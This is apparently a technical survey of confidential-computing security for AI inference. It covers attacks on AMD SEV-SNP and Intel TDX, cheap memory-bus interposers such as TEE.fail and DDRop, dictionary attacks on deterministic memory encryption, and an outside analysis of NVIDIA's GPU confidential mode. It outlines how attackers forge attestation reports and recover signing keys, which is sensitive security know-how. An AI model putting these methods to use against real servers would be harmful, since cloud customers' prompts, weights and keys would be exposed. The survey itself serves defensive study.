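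*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that the interconnect checks device routes first. A malicious BIOS can therefore define a device route that covers the addresses of the reverse map table (RMP). The co-processor's writes then never reach the table, which keeps its initial zeros. With the table in this state, the researchers could switch on debugging for a running VM and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to firmware that failed to verify that the routing settings were locked.

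Mior, made public in November 2026, is a separate flaw, and the researchers who found it say the fix for Fabricked does not affect it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how they again redirected the co-processor's writes during start-up, this time to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the co-processor reads the values back to check them, and a graphics card, unlike a route with no destination, can return what it received. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table had never been initialized, including the entry that protects the table itself.

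The hypervisor could now rewrite the table's protections. The researchers took a confidential VM whose policy forbade debugging, switched debugging on, and had the co-processor read and write the VM's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts over two test runs.

In a second test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one. The co-processor then signed attestation reports for the malicious VM that described the harmless image. Foreshadow required an attacker to steal a signing key to forge a report, but in this attack AMD's hardware signs the false report with its genuine key.

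The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. For its tests, the team altered the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. The company that owns the server can do this, but a customer renting a VM on it or an employee with access only to the hypervisor cannot. AI servers already have the graphics cards. The team ran the attack on one processor model, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135. It suspects that Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also vulnerable, but had no machine of either kind whose BIOS it could change. Ciphertext hiding, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading even encrypted memory, did not prevent the attack.

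The same group has found two more attacks that use the interconnect against the co-processor. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), from the group's website on these attacks, describes making the co-processor perform privileged writes for the attacker. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes a setting that makes the co-processor ignore the main cores' caches. The co-processor then works with out-of-date memory, and its writes can be lost when a core later overwrites them with older values. The researchers used this to forge the page that holds a VM's policy and turn on debugging. Staleus requires control of the hypervisor but not of the BIOS, which makes it easier to mount than Mior.

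Five such flaws suggest a weakness in the design as well as in its implementation. The co-processor enforces the rules for the whole machine, but through shared memory and an interconnect that other parties help configure. Intel TDX and Arm CCA are not vulnerable to Staleus because neither relies on such a co-processor.

### Leaks from a correctly configured machine

A host can also learn secrets without changing anything in the VM. TDXRay combines four techniques for watching an Intel TDX machine from the host. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) says that they produce a trace of memory accesses by page and by 64-byte cache line. The cache-line detail is 64 times finer than the page faults used against SGX. This matters for AI even when the model runs on a GPU, because the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens, usually runs on the CPU. It looks up pieces of the text in a large table, and the entries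 it reads depend on what the user wrote.

AMD assessed whether the work affected its products and concluded that such side channels are known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It gave the same answer in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* about attacks that use the processor's tools for monitoring and partitioning its cache. AMD recommends writing constant-time code, which is as hard for a whole AI serving system under SEV-SNP as it was under SGX.

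Skyfall, disclosed in the same week as Mior, obtains data rather than just a pattern of accesses. The data at an address can sit in one of several slots in a core's innermost cache. To save time, the processor guesses the slot from a short hash of the address, which different addresses can share. *SKYFALL*, the summary by ETH Zurich and Google researchers, explains that AMD's processors also compute these hashes for the physical addresses of protected data. An attacker can pick an ordinary address with a matching hash, and the processor briefly reads from the slot that holds the secret.

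The data must first be in the cache. The team found that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, the processor has already loaded some of the VM's saved registers and leaves them there without the usual cleanup. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To get the key, it modified the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but it says a real attacker could reach the same moment with SEV-Step. AMD treated Skyfall as a vulnerability and prepared microcode for it.

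### Outside reviews of TDX

Most of the attacks above concern AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's TDX is safer. Intel also distrusts the BIOS and supplies its own signed software to check the interconnect on each type of motherboard. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study these checks but soon gave up because Intel keeps them proprietary and undocumented, so they turned to AMD, which publishes more of its code.

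Google engineers spent nine months reviewing the first version of TDX with Intel's cooperation and published their results in April 2023. They considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security flaws, which Intel fixed before TDX was in general use. One flaw would have let an attacker run code in the highly privileged mode that loads the TDX module. A second joint review, published in February 2026, found five vulnerabilities in version 1.5 of the module, which can move a running VM from one server to another. The worst allowed a hostile host to make a VM debuggable during the move and so read all of its memory, the same outcome as in the attacks on AMD.

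These reviews are somewhat reassuring, because independent engineers saw the source code and Intel made fixes. They also show that each new feature brings new flaws into a module that every TDX customer has to trust. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among the advisories of November 2026. Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022), also from Google, did a similar review of AMD's technology, and their findings included an attack that weakened the RMP, three years before RMPocalypse.

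### Why researchers and chip makers disagree about severity

Chip makers rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. They give surprisingly low scores to attacks that let a host into a confidential VM.

| Attack | What the researchers achieved | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Theft of an RSA key, two password bypasses, control of the kernel | 3.2 (version 3.1) or 4.6 (version 4.0) |
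| RMPocalypse | Control of part of the RMP | 6.0 |
| Fabricked | Access to the VM's memory, forged attestation reports | 5.9 |
| Staleus | Access to the VM's memory | 4.0 |

The StackWarp researchers told SecurityWeek that attackers could steal keys and passwords and that SEV-SNP's integrity guarantee "can be effectively broken". AMD rated the flaw low on the older version of the severity scale.

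Part of the gap arises because CVSS lowers a score when the attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for an ordinary server, whose administrator can read everything anyway, but a customer pays for a confidential VM to keep the administrator out.

StackWarp's low score of 3.2 is due mostly to how AMD rates the damage. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists no loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity. AMD seems to have scored the immediate fault, a corrupted pointer, rather than what an attacker can do with it. Under the published formula, removing the deduction for requiring administrator rights would raise the score only to 4.3. Keeping that deduction but entering a high loss of both confidentiality and integrity, which a stolen key and a captured kernel would justify, gives 7.9. Making both changes gives 9.0, which counts as critical.

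AMD and the researchers also disagree about the facts of Staleus. The researchers report that the attack succeeds every time, whereas AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that a practical attack depends on precise timing. This entry alone accounts for the difference between Staleus's score of 4.0 and Fabricked's 5.9, because AMD's other entries for the two flaws are identical. AMD describes a VM losing recent changes while the co-processor copies its pages, which would take some luck. The researchers attacked the policy page instead, and the hypervisor sends the commands that make the co-processor write there, so it can probably choose the timing. For a model owner who regards the cloud operator as the adversary, the researchers' account is the better guide to the danger. The score mainly helps the operator decide which patch to install first.

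## Memory encryption and attacks on the memory bus

The attacks on confidential VMs described so far need only software. An attacker who can open the server can also attack the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. Access checks such as AMD's RMP run inside the processor, so they don't protect data on the bus. Only encryption does, and the encryption in current servers provides weaker guarantees than that in the first SGX processors.

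According to Intel (2025), the encryption engine sits directly in the path to the memory bus, so it encrypts everything that leaves the chip for memory and decrypts everything that returns. The processor normally generates the keys itself. (NVIDIA's H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory.)

### Why equal values give equal ciphertexts

Intel and AMD both use AES-XTS, a way of applying the AES cipher that cryptographers designed for disks. It works on blocks of 16 bytes. A processor reads and writes memory in cache lines of 64 bytes, so each line has four blocks. The engine turns a plaintext block P into a ciphertext block C as follows:

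C = AES(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = AES(K₂, a) ⊗ αʲ

K₁ and K₂ are secret keys, and ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or operation. The engine computes the tweak, T, by encrypting the line's physical address a and multiplying the result by αʲ, where α is a fixed constant and j is the block's position in the line.

Because of the tweak, the same value gives different ciphertexts at different addresses, and a ciphertext that an attacker moves to another address decrypts to noise. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the keys stay the same. The advantage is that the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, and the engine has nothing extra to store.

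Deterministic memory encryption with a fixed key always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. This is adequate against a thief who removes a chilled memory module, since the thief sees each ciphertext only once. It fails against someone who watches the bus while a program runs. Suppose that 15 bytes of a 16-byte block are always zero and the last byte is secret. The block then has only 256 possible ciphertexts at its address. An attacker who gets the program to write each value there once, for example by sending it known inputs, can record all 256 in a 4-kilobyte dictionary. The attacker can then look up any ciphertext the program later writes to that address and read the secret byte without learning the key.

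A 2026 technical paper from Intel describes the same weakness and calls AES-XTS a codebook. It suggests that programmers should mix random values into sensitive blocks. Doing this once only makes the dictionary larger, so the program has to use a new random value for every write and store it.

Model weights are a poor target for a dictionary attack because a block holds eight two-byte weights, which could have any of 2¹²⁸ values, and the weights don't change while the model runs. A prompt is more exposed. If a block holds one unknown token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 and the rest of the block is known, a complete dictionary needs only about 2 MB. Cryptographic keys are even better targets, because programs process them in small pieces and one stolen key can give access to everything else.

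Encryption also leaves the addresses on the bus readable. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses these addresses to record an enclave's memory accesses in fine detail, but only the accesses that miss the processor's caches.

### Counters and the integrity tree

The first SGX processors did not have the dictionary problem because their memory encryption engine kept a counter for every cache line and increased it at each write (Gueron, 2016, *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*). The engine used both the counter and the address in the encryption, so writing the same value twice gave two different ciphertexts.

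The engine also computed an authentication code for each line, a short tag that nobody can produce without a secret key. The tag covered the ciphertext and the counter, so any change to the line made the check fail. An attacker could still try a replay by restoring an old ciphertext with its old tag and counter. These three matched, so checking the tag alone did not reveal that they were out of date.

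To detect a replay, the engine also had to protect the counters. It grouped them into lines and gave each group a tag that depended on another counter one level up. Those counters were grouped and tagged in the same way, up to a few counters stored on the chip. This structure is a variant of the hash tree that uses authentication codes instead of hashes. To replay one line undetected, an attacker would also have to replay the counters at every level above it, including those on the chip, which an attacker on the bus could not change. This gave SGX freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written.

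If any check failed, the engine discarded the data and locked the memory controller. This froze the machine until someone restarted it with new keys, so an attacker had one guess per restart. Gueron called replay protection critical because without it, an attacker could run a forged enclave while the processor reported the identity of a legitimate one.

### Why the tree disappeared from servers

The tree grows with the memory it protects. If each node has eight branches, a 128 MB region needs seven levels to narrow to a single counter, because it contains 2,097,152 (8⁷) lines of 64 bytes. One terabyte contains about 17 billion lines, more than 8¹¹, so the tree needs 12 levels. Storing the top counters on the chip removes some levels, but on-chip memory is expensive.

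Each level can add a memory access to a read, unless the counter is already in a cache. With eight counters to a line, the counters also take up an eighth as much memory as the data, the next level takes an eighth of that, and all the levels together take about a seventh. On a server with 1 TB of protected data, that is about 146 GB, not counting the tags for the data.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Programs that used a lot of enclave memory had slowed down, mainly because fetching the tree used bandwidth. Removing it left only the small delay of encryption. According to a table in the paper, the new design still protects integrity and freshness against software attacks, but not against hardware attacks. It keeps data confidential only from an attacker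 who sees each ciphertext once.

Intel replaced the integrity tree's protection against software with checks that add less overhead. Server memory has spare bits for correcting errors, and Intel uses one of them to mark lines that an enclave wrote. If ordinary software reads such a line, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line without the mark, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

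The engineers also worried about aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same location in memory. An attacker could then change protected data through an address that the access checks allow. The spare bit catches aliases that lead into enclave memory from outside, but no hardware check catches aliases between two addresses inside it. Trusted firmware tests for those once, when the machine starts.

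### TDX's two modes and AMD's ciphertext hiding

Intel TDX offers two levels of protection. Logical integrity mode, the default, uses AES-XTS and an ownership bit like SGX's. A hypervisor that reads a confidential VM's memory gets a fixed pattern, so it cannot build a dictionary of ciphertexts.

The optional cryptographic integrity mode adds an authentication code of just under 30 bits to each line. The code covers the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit, so it detects altered lines, lines moved from another address and lines encrypted with another VM's key. Intel stores the code in the error-correction bits, which uses no extra bandwidth but leaves fewer bits for correcting errors.

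But the code doesn't include a counter, so the check still succeeds if an attacker puts back an old line with its old code at the original address. Intel lists no replay protection against physical attacks in either mode.

AMD's SEV-SNP originally let the hypervisor read a VM's ciphertext. Researchers used this to mount software-based dictionary attacks on VMs. Ciphertext hiding, available on Zen 5 server processors, makes the processor return a constant value to the hypervisor instead. But the encryption is unchanged, and the ciphertext still travels over the bus.

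### Five attacks on memory modules

In 2020, the usual estimate for the cost of equipment to monitor a server's memory bus was about $170,000, but the attacks since 2024 have cost far less.

| Attack | Memory | Method | Cost | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | Active, through an altered memory module | About $10 | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active interposer | Under $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Reading and changing enclave memory; forged SEV-SNP attestation |
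| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive interposer | Under $1,000 | SGX | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive interposer | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Theft of attestation keys and of signing keys inside a VM |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Active interposer | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | On TDX, debug access to a victim's memory and forged measurements |

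BadRAM alters the small chip that reports a memory module's size to the processor. The chip then reports double the real size, so every memory cell has two addresses. AMD responded with firmware that checks for these duplicate addresses when the machine starts.

Battering RAM gets past start-up checks because it creates the aliases later. Its interposer, which sits between the processor and a memory module, forces two of the address lines to a fixed level while the server is running (Keysight, 2025). The attacker can then capture a victim's ciphertext and put it back later. The attack is especially damaging for SGX on servers, which encrypts all enclaves with the same key. If the attacker's enclave now occupies the address that held the victim's data, the processor decrypts the restored ciphertext for the attacker.

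WireTap reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it. Researchers built its interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The attack worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use the older DDR4 memory.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, most of the same team extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic on outdated logic analyzers not designed for this purpose. They had to slow the memory bus down for this equipment to work.

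The interposer could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX. The team therefore worked out which addresses belonged to which module and modified the operating system to place the pages of interest on the module they were observing. They flushed the caches to force data onto the bus and tracked the enclave's progress through page faults, as the first attacks on SGX had done.

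Their target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel program that certifies the attestation keys on each machine. SGX and TDX both depend on it. The enclave signs with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme in which each signature uses a new secret number k. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

Here h is the hash of the message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get d = (s·k − h) / r mod n.

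To compute r, the enclave first fills a table with multiples of a publicly known point on a curve. It then works through k a few bits at a time and picks the matching table entry at each step. If it takes four bits at a time, for example, the table has only 16 entries. The researchers made a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and used it to identify the entries the enclave picked, which let them recover k piece by piece from a single signature.

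The machine was fully patched, and Intel's service rated it as up to date. With the machine's key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report for code running unprotected on any processor. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, which let them run a language model chat interface that passed both the CPU and GPU checks without TEE protection. Users of such a service would have exposed their prompts to the operator. The researchers also broke the confidentiality of two blockchain systems.

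Researchers extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL cryptographic library inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 machine with ciphertext hiding enabled. OpenSSL's code for these signatures is constant-time, which protects against an attacker who sees only addresses. It is not sufficient against an attacker with access to the memory bus, who can also compare the encrypted values.

When TEE.fail became public in October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

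### DDRop

A passive interposer can break confidentiality, but it cannot change what the processor reads. DDR5's redesigned command bus also makes the aliasing trick of Battering RAM impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to interfere with that bus. Its interposer drops selected writes, so memory keeps an old value and the processor later reads it as if it were new.

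DDR5 modules check each command for transmission errors. The interposer causes an error so that the module discards the command, then blocks the alert the module would normally send to the processor. The board is a compact set of analog switches that works at DDR5's full speed, so the attacker doesn't have to slow the bus and risk a customer noticing. The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten. That excludes assembly and research, but the team has published the designs and firmware, so another attacker would not have to repeat the research.

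The attacker needs brief physical access to the server to install the board, and must control the hypervisor and the BIOS. The rest of the attack runs in software. On TDX, it starts with a VM that the attacker owns. When this VM needs a new page for its page tables, the TDX module first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page still contains ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier. Because the key and address match, this ciphertext decrypts to page-table entries of the attacker's choice. This step works every time and lets the attacker's VM reach any physical address in the server.

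The researchers used this access in two ways. The first was to switch a victim's VM into debug mode. The debug setting is part of a control structure that the processor encrypts with the victim's key, which the attacker does not have. Whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random bits, which turn on debug mode half the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is above 99 percent. The hypervisor can then request the victim's memory in plaintext, copy it and put the original ciphertext back. The victim continues to run, and its attestation report shows nothing unusual.

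Cryptographic integrity mode prevents the first attack, because the authentication code reveals when data was encrypted with another VM's key. It doesn't prevent the second attack, in which the attacker changes the measurement of their own VM. The data is encrypted with the correct key, so the attacker can replace the measurement of a backdoored image with that of a legitimate one. The TDX module then signs a valid report for the backdoored VM. This is close to the danger Gueron described in 2016.

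The second result matters more to a model owner who has not yet sent the weights. A verifier would receive the expected measurement and release the weights to the attacker's VM, even if the server used the stricter mode. Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop does not yield a key that works on other machines, so the attacker has to produce each false report on a server with an interposer.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. They can also make AMD's confidential VMs use old data, but they demonstrated forged measurements only on TDX.

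### Remapping memory from software

In August 2026, the researcher Christopher Domas published a way to create aliases without touching the hardware. A memory controller translates each physical address into a position on a memory chip, and on some AMD processors software can change this translation while the machine is running. InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026) explains that the processor applies its access checks to the address before this translation. After the change, a permitted address can therefore pass the checks and still lead into protected memory. Domas used this method to reach the private memory of AMD's security co-processor.

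InfoQ sees the memory aliasing vulnerability as a risk to confidential computing, but no one has shown that it affects any current TEE. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) limits the problem to processor families 15h and 16h, which no longer receive security updates. These families date from the first half of the 2010s and predate SEV, which arrived with the next family, 17h, the first Zen processors. Antipov (2026), in *Используете ПК на процессоре AMD?*, notes that Domas tested family 16h partly because AMD still documented the relevant settings for it. AMD's public manuals omit those settings from 17h on, so outsiders cannot easily tell how newer chips behave.

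AMD adds that the attacker needs administrator rights, which the host of a TEE already has. Firmware can protect a TEE from this kind of attack by locking the memory settings before the TEE starts, as Intel's firmware does for SGX and TDX. The Fabricked and Mior attacks used comparable settings that had been left unlocked to redirect writes through AMD's interconnect.

### Whether physical attacks should count

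Neither Intel nor AMD treats interposer attacks as a flaw in its products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because the attacks are out of scope. Both companies had documented these limits years before.

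De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and list three ways an attacker could get to the hardware. A technician or contractor with access to the racks could install an interposer. Someone could plant one, or swap in a modified memory module, while the server is in transit. Or the authorities could compel the provider to grant access.

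Physical security helps more in some of these cases than in others. A large cloud company can keep the people who handle its servers from also controlling the hypervisor and the BIOS, so a lone technician would have the physical access that DDRop requires but not the software control. At a small hosting company, one person may have both. Separating duties does not help against a court order, because the company can be told to provide both kinds of access. If the operator itself is the adversary, its guards and locked doors do not keep the attacker out. Chuang and colleagues see the widest gap in this last case, because many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security.

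Bus attacks no longer require a well-funded laboratory, though the chip makers' position is consistent and the old integrity tree did add overhead.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Revoking a stolen key does not remove the weakness that exposed it. Some operators of decentralized networks have begun to check where a server is, or to accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. On these networks, a server needs more than a validly signed attestation report to receive secrets, and the customer again has to trust whoever vouches for the building.

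## Confidential mode on a single GPU

A confidential VM can safely use an untrusted disk or network card because those devices only store or carry data, which the VM can encrypt first. But a GPU has to compute on the prompt and the weights, so it needs them in plaintext. They also travel to the GPU over PCIe, the link between a processor and its devices, which a hostile operator can monitor and tamper with. The host can read an ordinary GPU's memory too, so the CPU's TEE would protect the data only until the VM sent it to the GPU.

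Two research designs preceded NVIDIA's confidential mode. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor but ran only in emulation, and HIX (2019) changed the interconnect but did not withstand physical attacks on it. NVIDIA could change the chip itself and built confidential mode into the H100. The company publishes only an outline of how the mode works. Much of the detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), in which a team at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the design from outside the company.

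### From reset to shared keys

The host switches confidential mode on, and the setting takes effect when the GPU resets. The GPU's firmware then wipes the chip's state and memory and sets up a hardware firewall before it enables PCIe. The host could also leave the mode off, so the customer has to check the GPU's attestation report before sending the GPU anything.

Three small processors on the GPU handle security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, after its boot ROM has checked the signature on its firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks it. The FSP then verifies the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), and that piece verifies the rest. The NVIDIA driver in the confidential VM supplies the GSP's firmware through unprotected memory. The host could alter it there, but the altered version would fail the signature check.

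The GSP manages the GPU's resources and takes commands from the driver. It also starts the third processor, SEC2, which NVIDIA designed specifically for confidential mode. SEC2 checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and erases memory. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 also sets up the protected memory and produces the attestation report, but in a 2023 talk NVIDIA said the FSP does both. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct because the firmware is closed. The answer makes little difference to customers, who have to trust both processors anyway.

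Next, the driver opens a session with the GSP using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and agreeing on keys with it. The two sides run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both compute the same secret. Someone listening on the link cannot compute that secret.

On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from that secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 are split evenly among eight copy engines, which move data into and out of GPU memory. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel.

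The firewall reserves most of the GPU's memory, for example 90 percent, as a protected region that the host cannot read or write over PCIe. Once a GPU compute engine has accessed this region, the hardware blocks that engine from all memory outside it, so a program cannot leak secrets by writing its results to unprotected memory.

### One prompt's route

The copy engines encrypt data with AES-GCM, which combines the key with a new value, the initialization vector (IV), for every message. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the same message therefore produces a different ciphertext each time, unlike with the AES-XTS encryption used for server memory. AES-GCM also computes a tag that reveals any change to the message.

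The sender and receiver each count messages and derive the IV from their own count. If the operator replays an old message, the receiver's count has increased, so the tag no longer matches. The link to the GPU is therefore protected against replay, unlike current server memory.

A prompt travels through the machine as follows:

1. The prompt arrives over TLS. The confidential VM decrypts it in private memory, and the tokenizer turns it into a list of numbers.
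2. The driver encrypts the list with a copy engine's key and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is unprotected memory that both the VM and the GPU can access. The GPU cannot fetch the list from private memory, because the CPU blocks devices from those pages.
3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the list into the protected region.
4. The driver sends the commands that start the computation. It encrypts and signs these too.
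5. The GPU runs the model on plaintext and produces a token.
6. A copy engine encrypts the token with the key for the opposite direction and writes it to the bounce buffer. The driver decrypts it in private memory, and the server sends it to the user over TLS.

The last two steps repeat until the answer is complete. The weights take the same route to the GPU, but only once, when the server loads the model. Existing programs run unchanged because the driver and the firmware do the extra work. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that this work slows programs that move a lot of data much more than programs that mostly compute. When the customer leaves, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware wipes it again.

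### Plaintext in GPU memory

NVIDIA leaves the H100's memory unencrypted because it considers memory in the same package as the GPU chip safe from "everyday physical attack tools". The memory has no slot for an interposer, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues expect this would destroy the chip in many cases, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

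The other reason is speed. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that because a GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, encrypting its memory would slow each access prohibitively. That may overstate the slowdown, since server processors encrypt their memory with only a small delay, though a GPU's memory carries far more traffic.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, encrypts GPU memory. *CloakLM* describes Blackwell's memory as plaintext protected by access control, like Hopper's. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, but its researchers could not test this because they could not rent a B100 in confidential mode. A customer who needs encrypted GPU memory should not assume that Blackwell has it.

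Because the protected region is not encrypted, its confidentiality depends on the firewall. A firmware flaw that opened the region to the host would expose plaintext, whereas a similar flaw on a CPU might expose only ciphertext.

The CPU is still the easier physical target. The confidential VM's memory is in ordinary modules and holds the session keys, the prompt before it goes to the GPU and the answer after it comes back. Someone who breaks the VM with an interposer or a malicious hypervisor can get all of these without attacking the GPU, so confidential mode on the GPU is no stronger than the TEE on the CPU.

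### Direct access without bounce buffers

Blackwell adds encryption for NVLink, the connection between GPUs. For a single GPU, the more important addition is hardware support for direct access to a confidential VM's private memory, which would make the bounce buffer unnecessary.

Direct access combines SPDM with two other standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential VM. When the host assigns a GPU to a VM, a trusted manager on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which accepts or rejects the GPU.

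After that, the GPU may read and write the VM's private memory. A unit called the IOMMU enforces this by checking every memory access by a device. On AMD processors, Asad and colleagues explain, the IOMMU consults the RMP and refuses device access to a VM's private pages unless the VM has accepted the device.

Giving the GPU direct access to the VM's memory removes the extra copying and the encryption work on the CPU. The driver's developers also no longer have to decide whether to encrypt each kind of data. But the VM has to trust the GPU much more, because a compromised GPU could read other secrets in the VM's memory, whereas with a bounce buffer it can read only what the VM sends it.

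Direct access requires support from the CPU, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them, the firmware, the driver and the VM's kernel, and the software has lagged behind the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur still described direct access as a future alternative in August 2025. Under version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, both Hopper and Blackwell used only bounce buffers, according to release notes cited by Gu and colleagues. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for link encryption and device authentication, and its developers planned the rest for later versions. In August 2026, Asad and colleagues wrote that current AMD processors support direct access and that AMD's attestation report shows whether a platform has it. A customer renting a confidential GPU in late 2026 should expect bounce buffers unless the provider can show otherwise.

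In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's GPUs as the only accelerators with a TEE that were arriving on a large scale. Researchers have also designed TEEs for IPUs and NPUs, AI chips whose hardware they could modify more freely.

### What the outside analysis found

The IBM and Ohio State team first published its work as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) and extended it for MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems. NVIDIA's kernel drivers are open source, so the team added code to log what the drivers sent to the GPU. CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs use the GPU, is closed source, so the team replaced the cryptographic library it calls with a version that recorded each call. The team then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

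The test server had eight H100s and two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP. Confidential mode on that machine did not support multiple GPUs at once, so the team gave each confidential VM one GPU.

The first experiment tested the firewall. The team acted as a hostile host and read all 4,194,304 positions in the address range of the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what these registers do, and the team asked the company why they need to stay readable.

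The team then examined six paths that data takes between the VM and the GPU.

| Path | Protection | What remains exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Queue headers and pointers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Rough size of a transfer, from its timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that moves with each fault |
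| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | Encrypted commands, after a signed setup by SEC2 | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals |
| Erasing freed memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves and the completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Not verifiable | Unknown |

The unencrypted queue headers are the clearest leak. They show the host which commands are waiting, and a command's length can reveal its type. The host could also change the pointers so that the GPU repeats, skips or reorders commands, although it can't forge them. Gu and colleagues raise this possibility but report no attack that uses it. They recommend encrypting the headers as well.

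The timing leak is coarser. The team timed 4,394 transfers over the life of a VM, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

With unified memory, a host could redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands, but SEC2 would reject any command without a valid signature. The 2025 version classified this as denial of service, which is out of scope, while the 2026 version judges it more harshly, as a partial loss of integrity. Neither version shows an attacker running their own commands.

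SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its completion signals are unencrypted. A host might falsely signal to the driver that SEC2 has erased some memory. The harm is probably limited, because the memory stays inside the protected region and a reset wipes it before the next customer uses the GPU.

CUDA is the largest gap in the analysis because prompts and weights travel through it. The team saw CUDA fetch the keys it would need to encrypt them, and NVIDIA says CUDA does encrypt them, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the code.

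None of the findings exposes a prompt or a model weight. Gu and colleagues conclude that the mode protects most of the data but not always the information around it. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, and their paper mentions no reply. They noticed that newer drivers have two separate keys for memory-erase commands, one of them unused, and they speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt those commands.

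### Counters, timers and neighbours

Developers find out why a program is slow with profilers, which rely on performance counters that record events inside the GPU. The counts can also reveal what another person's program is doing, so confidential mode disables the counters. NVIDIA offers a separate development mode that keeps the bounce buffers and encrypted transfers but allows profiling. A customer should use it only with test data, and a verifier should reject a production GPU running in development mode.

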